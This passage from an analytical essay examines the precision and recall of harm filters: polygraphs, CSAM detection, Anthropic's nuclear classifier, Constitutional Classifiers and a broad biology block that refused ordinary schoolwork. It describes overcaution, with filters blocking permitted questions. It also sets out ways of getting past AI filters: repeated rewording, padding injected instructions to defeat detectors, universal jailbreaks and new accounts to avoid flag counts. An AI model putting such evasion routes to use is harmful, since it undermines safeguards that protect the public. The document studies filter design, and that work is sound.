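Hernström and colleagues tried to use this tendency in MASAI. They explain that they showed radiologists the risk scores partly so that the radiologists would know how common cancer was in the group they were reading. They hoped for fewer false alarms among low-risk women and fewer misses among high-risk ones. The trial's results are consistent with that hope, but they cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks on the images.

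The effect means that an AI company's human reviewers may miss more harmful conversations when the filter that sends them cases is less precise. Only 2% of the conversations the narrow filter flags are harmful, so a reviewer would see about 49 harmless conversations for each harmful one. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful ones, as Wolfe's searchers did with their targets at a prevalence of 1%, the filter and reviewers together would catch about 67% of harmful conversations instead of 95%. The experiments used images, so people reading conversations may do better or worse.

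### Tumors do not rephrase

Spies and intruders adapt to avoid detection, unlike tumors or the eye pressure in the glaucoma example, so the medical comparison gives little help with them. Fienberg (2002), who chaired the polygraph committee, points out in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, his statement presenting its findings, that the example of ten spies assumes none of them uses countermeasures. The National Research Council found that people can deliberately alter every bodily response the polygraph measures, and it worried most about trained spies, who have the motive and the means to learn how. A filter's average recall can therefore be a poor guide to its recall against the most dangerous users.

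In the study of hijacked agents, several detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, and the attacker writes part of that text. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the recall of the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent, so the result shows that the detectors are fragile but doesn't demonstrate a working attack.

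Users of AI models have another advantage, which is that a refusal tells them to try again. In medicine, repetition favors the screener, because a tumor that one mammogram misses may be larger and easier to see at the next. With a filter, repetition favors the person trying to get past it. If each new wording had an independent chance of 1 − R of slipping through, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be

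1 − R^k

A user who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one past the narrow filter, which has 95% recall, and an 89% chance with the diffuse filter, which has 80% recall. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. A filter that recognizes the substance of a request will stop most rewordings of it, so the formula can overstate the user's chances. It can also understate them, because a user may learn from each refusal. An operator can give away less by silently alerting a reviewer instead of refusing, but then the user gets the answer.

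Counting flags by account can also expose a user whose last attempt succeeded, because someone who tries ten wordings against the narrow filter will set it off nine or ten times on average, while an ordinary user almost never will. But the count is weaker evidence than it seems. A virologist or a security engineer can also set off the filter ten times in a week, and because the same harmless feature of her work causes every flag, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first, just as a second filter may add little to the first. An attacker who knows about the count can also open a new account to avoid it.

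## Nuclear weapons questions and known abuse images

A filter is easiest to build and check when someone can state in advance exactly what it should catch. The US government has spent decades deciding which facts about nuclear weapons to keep secret, and child protection organizations keep lists of images they have confirmed as child sexual abuse. Few other harms have such firm definitions. Even these definitions cover only part of each harm, and filters make more mistakes on the rest.

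### A list from the nuclear weapons agency

A private company cannot easily judge which questions about nuclear physics are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year "red-teaming" Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of it. The agency then gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

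To protect its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts. It generated hundreds of them from NNSA's example prompts, some concerning and some benign, and the agency checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

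### What a few hundred prompts can rule out

We can work out the test's mix of prompts from these three figures. The classifier flagged no benign prompts, so every error was a miss. Misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so concerning prompts were 0.038/0.052, or about 73%, of the total. The mix in real traffic is very different. The 96.2% score depends on the test's mix, and the same classifier would have scored 97.4% on a test with equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts.

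A test with so few benign prompts says little about false alarms. Anthropic gives the total only as "hundreds", while FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts it at more than 300. If it was 300, about 80 were benign. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out what zero errors in a small sample can show. If the true false-positive rate on such prompts is F, the chance that n benign prompts all pass is (1 − F)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any F that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest rate that remains possible solves

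(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small F, ln(1 − F) is close to −F, so

F ≈ 3/n

With 80 benign prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 3.7%. The table shows what that rate would mean if one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, and how many benign prompts a more informative test would need. The one-in-100,000 figure is an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't publish the prevalence.

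| Benign prompts, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate still possible | Lowest precision still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| 320,000 | 0.0009% | 50% |

If 100 of 10 million exchanges were harmful, a classifier in the first row would catch 95 of them. The test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to 370,000 false alarms.

The false-positive rate in actual use is probably far below 3.7%. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, which makes them harder to classify than most of what people ask Claude, so the spectrum effect benefits the operator here. If one harmless exchange in 1,000 touches on a nuclear subject, and the classifier flags 3.7% of those and no other harmless exchanges, the overall false-positive rate is 0.0037% and precision is about 20%.

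Anthropic can also estimate the classifier's false-positive rate without more test prompts. Almost all live traffic is harmless, so staff need only review the flagged exchanges and divide the number of false flags by the number of exchanges screened. The company says the classifier performs well on real conversations but does not give this rate.

Recall is harder to measure. The classifier scored 94.8% on about 220 concerning prompts, which is compatible with a true recall of roughly 91% to 97% if chance is the only source of error. The larger uncertainty is whether the prompts resemble what a would-be bomb maker would write. The prompts came from NNSA's examples and the classifier from its indicators. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing. A dangerous line of questioning that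 the agency didn't think of would therefore be missing from both the classifier and the test.

Anthropic offers one piece of evidence that avoids this problem. During routine testing, some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. The company doesn't say how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any.

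Coverage also limits recall. When Anthropic announced the classifier in 2025, it was running experimentally on only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share were 10%, the classifier would catch at most about 9.5% of harmful conversations.

### When the news changes the traffic

After deployment, events in the Middle East led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the unchanged classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. In the example above, if nuclear subjects rose from one harmless exchange in 1,000 to one in 100, precision would fall from 20% to 2.5%. A test set written in advance is unlikely to include conversations about later news events.

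Anthropic found that a second step, hierarchical summarization, corrected these mistakes by reviewing many flagged conversations together. A single question about a country's uranium stocks may be ambiguous, but hundreds of similar questions in the same week, all mentioning the same event, are clearly about current affairs. The classifier didn't have this evidence because it read one conversation at a time. Grouping conversations could also hide a real threat, because someone with bad intentions who asks during a crisis may end up in the same group as people following the news. Anthropic does not report how often the step clears a conversation that it should not.

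### Whether a miss would matter

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the filter protects anyone. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports that she called the company's promise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

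Her objection is about C_FN, the cost of a miss, rather than the error rates. If Claude could not tell a weapons program anything useful, C_FN would be close to zero and almost no false alarms would be justified. The argument is strongest for actual secrets and weaker for help with assembling and interpreting public physics, which a model could give without having seen a classified document. NNSA's own assessments of Claude are directly relevant, but outsiders cannot check them.

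The list may also be too narrow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that consulted nuclear security experts, highlights the risk that AI could speed up existing threats to nuclear infrastructure by making attacks easier to plan. Questions about a power station's guards or cooling systems might match none of the indicators for weapons development. Adding such questions to the list would extend the filter's coverage but also flag more engineers and safety inspectors.

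### Matching known images

Filters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) show how much errors depend on what a filter has to detect. Companies look for copies of known images, new images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online with the aim of sexual abuse. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects error figures for 2023 and 2024 from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo.

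For known images, software reduces each file to a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of images already confirmed as CSAM. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies. Perceptual hashes also find cropped, resized or filtered copies. Neither method requires judging what the picture shows, because a person did that before the image went on the list. This is signature detection, as in Axelsson's account of computer intrusions.

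The Commission cites an estimate from testing that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching tool, wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified over 26,000 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. If PhotoDNA had done all the checking at the estimated error rate, it would have produced about 0.2 false matches that year, for a precision above 99.999%. Precision is this high because the likelihood ratio is in the billions, even though the harm is rarer here than in the narrow filter's example, where precision was 2%.

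Google's hash matching has a much higher error rate in practice than the one false match in 50 billion estimated for PhotoDNA. Google's reviewers failed to confirm 10 of the 1,834 items flagged in 2024, or 0.54%, and 18 of 1,576 the year before. The rates differ partly because Google divides its errors by the number of flagged items, while the PhotoDNA estimate divides them by the number of harmless images. But at the PhotoDNA rate, Google would have to scan about 500 billion images to get ten errors, so most of its errors probably have another cause. An image may be on the list by mistake, Google may accept looser matches, or its reviewers may disagree with whoever confirmed the original. The Commission doesn't give the cause, though it notes that several companies have analysts check the quality of the hashes.

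Meta's error rate looks lower still, at 0.12% in 2024, but it includes only the mistakes that users appealed successfully. Users appealed Meta's action on about 76,900 of 1.5 million items, and Meta restored about 1,800, or 2.3% of those appealed. Nobody knows the error rate among the items that weren't appealed. Some users may not have appealed because they had no defense, while others may have been innocent but given up. Microsoft reversed initial decisions connected with 34 items but judged that it had too little data to calculate a rate.

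A fingerprint cannot match an image that is not on the list, so recall on new material is zero until someone finds and confirms it. Generative AI makes this limitation more serious because each image it makes is new. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that receives companies' reports, counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

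### Classifiers for new images

To find new images, companies use classifiers that have learned from examples what CSAM looks like. The Commission repeats a figure from Thorn, which makes detection software, that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The second number doesn't follow from the first. At 99% precision the odds that a flag is correct are 99 to 1, so the odds formula gives

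99 = p / (1 − p) × R / 0.001

Recall cannot exceed 1, so p/(1 − p) must be at least 0.099. This means the two figures are compatible only if at least 9% of the files are CSAM. That could be true of a test set or of files that someone already suspects.

Abuse images are rare in ordinary traffic. If Microsoft had run a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate on its 9.6 billion items, it would have had about 9.6 million false alarms. Even if the classifier had caught every abuse image, that would be about 370 false alarms for each real find. For 99% of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 37 million. A classifier that looks almost perfect in testing may therefore work well for sorting seized files but produce too many false alarms for scanning everyone's photographs.

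Companies reduce the damage by having people check the flags. In 2023 Google had staff review all media that its systems flagged as possible new CSAM before reporting it. But an image may not contain the information a reviewer needs. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's medical condition at a nurse's request. Google flagged the photos, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google did not restore the account.

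Hash matching would not have flagged this father's photo, because it was not on any list of known abuse images. The classifier had to judge an image that was innocent because of why he took it and whom he sent it to. A reviewer who sees only the photo has little more information than the classifier, and so is likely to make the same errors. The police could learn the context by asking the father and his doctor.

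### Detecting grooming in text

Grooming may involve no forbidden image. Detection tools score a conversation on a series of characteristics and combine the scores into an estimated probability of grooming. The company chooses the probability at which a conversation is flagged, and human moderators usually read the flagged conversations.

Yubo's moderators took no action on 20% of the cases flagged as grooming in 2023 and 13% in 2024. The 2024 figure implies a precision of 87%, which Yubo calls accuracy. That is higher than one might expect for a harm that is so hard to define, perhaps partly because grooming is presumably more common on an app where young people meet strangers than in ordinary email. Yubo may also use a strict threshold, and its figures do not include recall. Moderators have to infer an adult's intentions from the same words that the tool scored, whereas an analyst can confirm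 that a file is a copy.

A useful tool must also detect grooming early. The Commission points to text detection as a way to intervene before a child has shared an image. At that stage, the conversation may look much like a harmless friendship. Waiting for more messages would make the two easier to tell apart, but it would also give the adult more time with the child.

| | Known images | New images | Grooming |
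|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | One file and a list | One file | A developing conversation |
| Who decides what counts | Analysts, before the scan | Reviewers, after the flag | Moderators, by inferring intent |
| Typical hard negatives | Almost none | Medical and family photos | Ordinary friendly talk |
| Reported share of flags that were wrong, 2024 | 0.54% (Google) | No separate figure from live services | 13% (Yubo) |

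The underlying harm in every column is the sexual abuse of children, and the law treats all of it as grave. For a filter, though, the first column is a narrow category and the last is a diffuse one. Across the columns, the definition becomes less exact, hard negatives become more common, and the filter has to assess a conversation and its purpose rather than a single file. A single error rate for a company's "CSAM detection" therefore averages over very different tasks.

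### Reports that turn out not to be crimes

Police figures suggest far more errors than company figures do. NCMEC sent Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) 205,728 reports in 2024, but only 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The share was also close to half in 2023, when 89,336 reports were relevant (Bundestag, 2025) out of about 180,000 that Germany received.

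The 48% figure doesn't measure the filters' error rate. The reports come from many services and detection methods, and companies file them with an American organization, whereas the BKA applies German law. An image can break a company's rules, or be illegal in the United States, without being a crime in Germany. Google's reviewers and the German police may both have labeled their cases correctly under different standards. The police figure is still the better guide to the burden on investigators, who have to look at nearly 100,000 reports a year that lead to no criminal case.

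Not every relevant report becomes a separate case. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the BKA as saying the office passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. Part of the drop may come from combining reports. Sweden told the Commission that one police report can cover several company reports about the same user. Sweden and Estonia are the only EU countries to confirm that their conviction figures come solely from NCMEC reports. Sweden received 22,592 reports in 2023 and recorded 95 such convictions, though many convictions follow reports from earlier years.

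### The European dispute over scanning

European Union electronic privacy law normally restricts the scanning of private messages. A temporary exemption introduced in 2021 let companies search for CSAM voluntarily, and EU institutions argued for much of 2026 over whether to renew it. In March, members of the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and the exemption lapsed after April 3. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*.

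In July the EU restored the exemption until April 3, 2028. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains that the new version covers grooming as well as images but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

Negotiators are still trying to agree on permanent rules, and they disagree about the same three detection tasks. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarizes a leaked German diplomatic cable of November 18. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would allow searches for both kinds of images, and some only for known images. France and Hungary insist on including grooming. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament wants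 searches limited to known material and to specific users, with a judge's permission.

Limiting searches to suspects has the same effect as limiting polygraph tests to staff in sensitive posts, because it raises the prior odds. If a new-image classifier had a 0.1% false-positive rate and, generously, perfect recall, its precision would be about 0.3% on Microsoft's traffic. On suspects' accounts, if one file in 100 were CSAM, its precision would be 91%. But the classifier would miss any CSAM on the accounts of people nobody suspects, and voluntary scanning is often how suspicion first arises.

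Many opponents of scanning object to the search itself, not only to false alarms. If false alarms were the only concern, Parliament's combination of limits would be odd, because a requirement of prior suspicion is least needed for fingerprint matching, which makes very few mistakes, and most needed for searches for new images or grooming. The German Bar Association demands concrete suspicion and a judge's order for any search of private messages, an objection that would hold even if detection were perfect. Its president says that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Supporters such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organization, reply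 that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy.

The evidence on benefits doesn't settle the dispute. The European Commission concludes that voluntary reporting contributes significantly to protecting children and sees no sign that the exemption is disproportionate. It also admits that its data are insufficient for a definitive answer and cannot link companies' reports to convictions. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, calls it reckless to make the exemption permanent on that basis. He is right about the gap in the data, but the same gap prevents him from showing that scanning does little good.

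By December 2 the negotiators had not reached an agreement, and their next meeting was due on December 8. The Bar Association warns that a new proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Companies might then scan content on a user's own device before encrypting it.

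Encryption affects recall more than any likely improvement in the detectors would. NCMEC's reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, and it attributes the worldwide decline in reports partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. A scanner on the company's servers has zero recall on messages it cannot read, even for an image whose fingerprint has been on the list for years.

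## Biological weapons requests

Biology has no counterpart to the nuclear agency's list of indicators. Most of the relevant science is public, and many techniques that would help someone make a weapon also help people make vaccines and drugs. Anthropic's filter for biological weapons requests was narrow in 2025. Anthropic widened it to cover almost all of biology in June 2026, then partly narrowed it two months later.

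### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains filters from a set of written rules, called a constitution, that lists which kinds of content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers add translated, reworded and disguised versions. They train two classifiers on these examples and on ordinary harmless requests.

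One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and retrain both classifiers.

The 2025 researchers were mainly worried about people without scientific training. Such a person would need detailed, correct answers to nearly every question in a long process and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A single miss would therefore do little harm. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a filter that work for almost any question in a subject. They illustrate the point with a simple model in which a weapon takes N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer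 at each. The chance of a complete set is then

0.6^N

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who can retry each step would do better.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unfiltered model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a product.

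The researchers then greatly expanded the list of allowed content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. With the same weapons rules, the revised system refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version with rules for chemical weapons alone cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, where more harmless questions resemble harmful ones.

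The researchers chose these thresholds by capping the false-positive rate on several collections of harmless requests and maximizing recall under those caps. They did not assign a weight to either kind of error, but a cap still implies how much weight one gets relative to the other.

### Judging the request and the answer together

The 2025 system read requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer whose meaning was clear only from the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced its two classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the new one, about half as many per attempt. The new classifier cost 50% more to run.

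To reduce computation, the researchers screened all traffic with a lightweight first stage and sent only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more computation. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flagged exchange gets a closer check instead of a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer). The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

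A second test adds most when its errors differ from those of the first, and probes seem to help in this way. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and an ordinary classifier were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. This is good evidence that probes and classifiers miss different attacks, but weaker evidence that they raise different false alarms, which would require the same comparison on harmless requests. By itself, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

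The researchers ran the complete system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

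Filters have lower recall against determined adversaries than on ordinary harmful requests, and a company can measure recall against adversaries only by paying people to attack the filter. Cunningham and colleagues report 1,736 hours of such testing on their final system, in about 198,000 attempts. Testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. The researchers rank this system as their most robust, but one discovery is weak evidence for a ranking. In 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-stage version, which had no probe, testers found five serious weaknesses. If discoveries come at random, testers would find at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts about half the time, even in a system with exactly that rate.

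Paid testing can also overstate a filter's strength. For the earlier two-stage version, experts outside the bounty program found, with substantial effort, universal jailbreaks that the program had missed. In Anthropic's public trial of a 2025 system, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial made attacks easier than they would be in reality, because participants could have their answers graded immediately and the company did not repair the filter during the trial.

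### A ceiling on precision

The share of traffic that a filter refuses, together with the prevalence of harm, sets an upper limit on its precision. Let s be the share refused. It consists of catches and false alarms, so s = pR + (1 − p)F, and the precision formula becomes

P = pR / s

Recall cannot exceed 1, so

P ≤ p / s

If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the filter refuses 0.05% of requests, it refuses 50 requests for every harmful one it receives. Even if it catches every harmful request, its precision is only 2%, meaning that 98% of its refusals are false alarms. For half of the refusals to be correct at the same refusal rate, at least one request in 4,000 would have to be harmful.

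The bound is useful because an outsider can apply it without knowing the filter's recall or false-positive rate. The table again uses an assumed prevalence of one in 100,000.

| System | Weapons covered | Share of traffic refused | Highest possible precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four kinds | 44% | 0.002% |
| 2025 revised version | All four kinds | 1.74% | 0.06% |
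| 2025 revised version | Chemical only | 0.38% (increase) | 0.3% |
| Older design, as retested in 2026 | All four kinds | 0.073% | 1.4% |
| 2026 final system | All four kinds | 0.05% | 2% |

When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design under the same broad rules as the new system, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, compared with 0.05% for the new system, a drop of about a third. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, which is misleading because its starting figure, 0.38%, is an increase over the refusals of an unfiltered model, measured on a small sample with rules for chemical weapons alone. The new system's large and well-supported gain is its lower use of computing. A two-stage version without a probe refused less traffic, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing.

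### Why Fable 5 launched with most biology blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, five months after publishing a filter that refused one request in 2,000. The new model would not answer most questions about biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient to release this class of model publicly.

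Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that the company had long blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons but was no longer certain that this was enough. This was because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic's new models beat specialized protein models without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

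The concern about well-resourced groups undermines the reasoning behind the 2025 filter. A novice needs help with every step and has to ask for it in ways that reveal the purpose. A state laboratory employs scientists who can do most of the work, check answers for errors and ask only about the few steps they can't do themselves. Each harmful request the filter misses therefore matters more, and the questions look like those of any other laboratory. Anthropic itself warns that sophisticated actors know how to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The harm is still rare and grave, as in a narrow category, but as with diffuse harms, a single exchange may no longer reveal it.

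When a classifier detected a request to Fable 5 on a filtered subject, such as biology or chemistry, the system fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and told the user. Anthropic reported that its filters, including those for hacking and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the share was close to 5% and one session in 100,000 was harmful, at most one interrupted session in 5,000 would have involved a harmful request.

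Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. Launching with a broad filter was clearly better for the large majority of users, who never ask about biology. It made little difference to biologists, because Opus 4.8 would have been the best Claude model available to them during the delay anyway. This argument applies only until the company could have built a better filter, so it supports launching with a broad filter much more strongly than it supports keeping the filter broad.

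### 43 of 120 exam questions

An unsigned analysis, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some idea of how broad the filter was. It sent Fable 5, one at a time, the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 when they were sent the same way.

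| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another was about how long the body takes to restore an energy store in muscle after hard exercise.

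The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the author chose. The rates for individual subjects are more informative, though 15 questions is a small sample. If the filter blocked fewer than about 82% of high-school biology questions in general, it would have had less than a 5% chance of blocking all 15. The author emphasizes that the filter blocked more school biology than virology, but the sample is too small to show that it does so in general. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 10% of the time.

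The count of 43 could also be too low. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests of the model, reports that the author sent the questions through Claude Code, a program that automatically passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log. The author counted a question as blocked only when it produced an error message, so any question that Opus 4.8 answered without the author noticing would have counted as a success for Fable 5.

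Anthropic writes that it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. This supports the results of an anonymous test of 120 questions, which would be weak evidence on its own. In the test, the block extended to school material, but none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked. With a sample that small, the true block rate for those subjects could still be as high as about 6%.

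### When blocking a whole subject is rational

If allowing a harmful request is a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a filter minimizes expected harm by blocking any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

Suppose that 2% of a company's 10 million exchanges are about biology and that 100 of these 200,000 are harmful. The company already has a narrow filter and is considering whether to block the rest of the subject as well. The odds that an exchange which passed the narrow filter is harmful are

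p_b / (1 − p_b) × (1 − R) / (1 − F)

where p_b is the prevalence within biology, here one in 2,000. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of a request that does not set off the filter. F is small enough to ignore. Blocking everything is rational if these odds exceed C_FP/C_FN.

| Recall of the narrow filter | Harmful share of the biology it lets through | Block all biology if a miss is worse than a false block by a factor of more than |
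|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 99.8% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At a ratio of a million to one, a narrow filter with 95% recall is therefore not good enough, and the company should block the whole subject. The filter would have to catch at least 99.8% of harmful requests before the company could let unflagged requests through. A company that doubts its filter's recall against determined adversaries has a reason to block broadly even if the filter does very well in ordinary tests.

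This calculation assigns the same probability of harm to every request that passes the narrow filter. A question about giraffes and natural selection is obviously much less dangerous than the average biology request. Lowering its probability of harm from one in 2,000 to below one in a million takes evidence that makes harm more than 500 times less likely, and any biology teacher could supply that by reading the question. The one-in-a-million threshold alone therefore doesn't justify blocking school biology. Blocking it is justified only if the classifier also can't yet tell schoolwork from research reliably enough, which Anthropic said was the case at launch.

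### Uplift, other models and lost research

The million-to-one ratio is an assumption, and three disputed quantities determine whether it is reasonable. One is uplift, the extra ability that an answer gives to someone planning an attack. The cost of a miss is roughly

C_FN = (increase in the probability of a successful attack) × (damage the attack would do)

If a false block costs a user the equivalent of one dollar, the ratio implies that an average miss does $1 million of expected damage. For an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, this means that a miss raises the probability of success by one in a million on average. That increase is plausible for a model that can do expert work, but far too high for one that only repeats textbooks.

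Public evidence does not come close to measuring this probability. In the system card, the safety report that accompanied the launch, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. The company judges that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. The published gene-therapy test shows real skill at one useful task but does not show how much more likely an attack becomes, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account for the rest.

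Uplift also depends on what else is available. If another company's model would answer the same question equally well, a request that Fable 5's filter misses adds little uplift, and blocking it mostly sends the user to the other model. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". That can be true of the most capable model at launch and become false when a competitor catches up, so a filter that was justified in June might not be a year later. But if every developer relaxed its filter because the others might relax theirs, there would soon be no barrier.

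Blocked users still get an answer from a weaker fallback model, so the filter prevents only the harm that Fable 5 would add to that model's help. By August the company had replaced the fallback model, Opus 4.8, with the newer Opus 5. A better fallback model makes false alarms less of a problem for legitimate users, but if it is also better at biology, the filter prevents less harm.

The harm from a false block varies even more than uplift does. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes one false block in genomics. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, and wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. The task was software engineering, but the filter flagged his detailed plan at once and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already rewritten several other programs with Opus models and later completed the new version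 of salmon, so the block delayed and inconvenienced him but did not stop the project.

Other losses are larger than a single answer. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task, which can waste hours of the model's work. The best evidence of what drug developers were missing comes from Anthropic, whose protein designers sped up parts of the drug design process by about ten times with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

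If blocking a drug developer does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a homework question, the ratio for that request falls from a million to a thousand, and the filter should act only when the chance of harm exceeds about one in 1,000. A single threshold for all of biology would therefore be wrong for some users. But requests with great medical value often also have the greatest potential for misuse, so C_FP and the probability of harm rise together. When a vaccine team and a weapons team would ask for the same thing, examining the request more closely will not distinguish them.

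### Moving the threshold, improving the filter and redefining the harm

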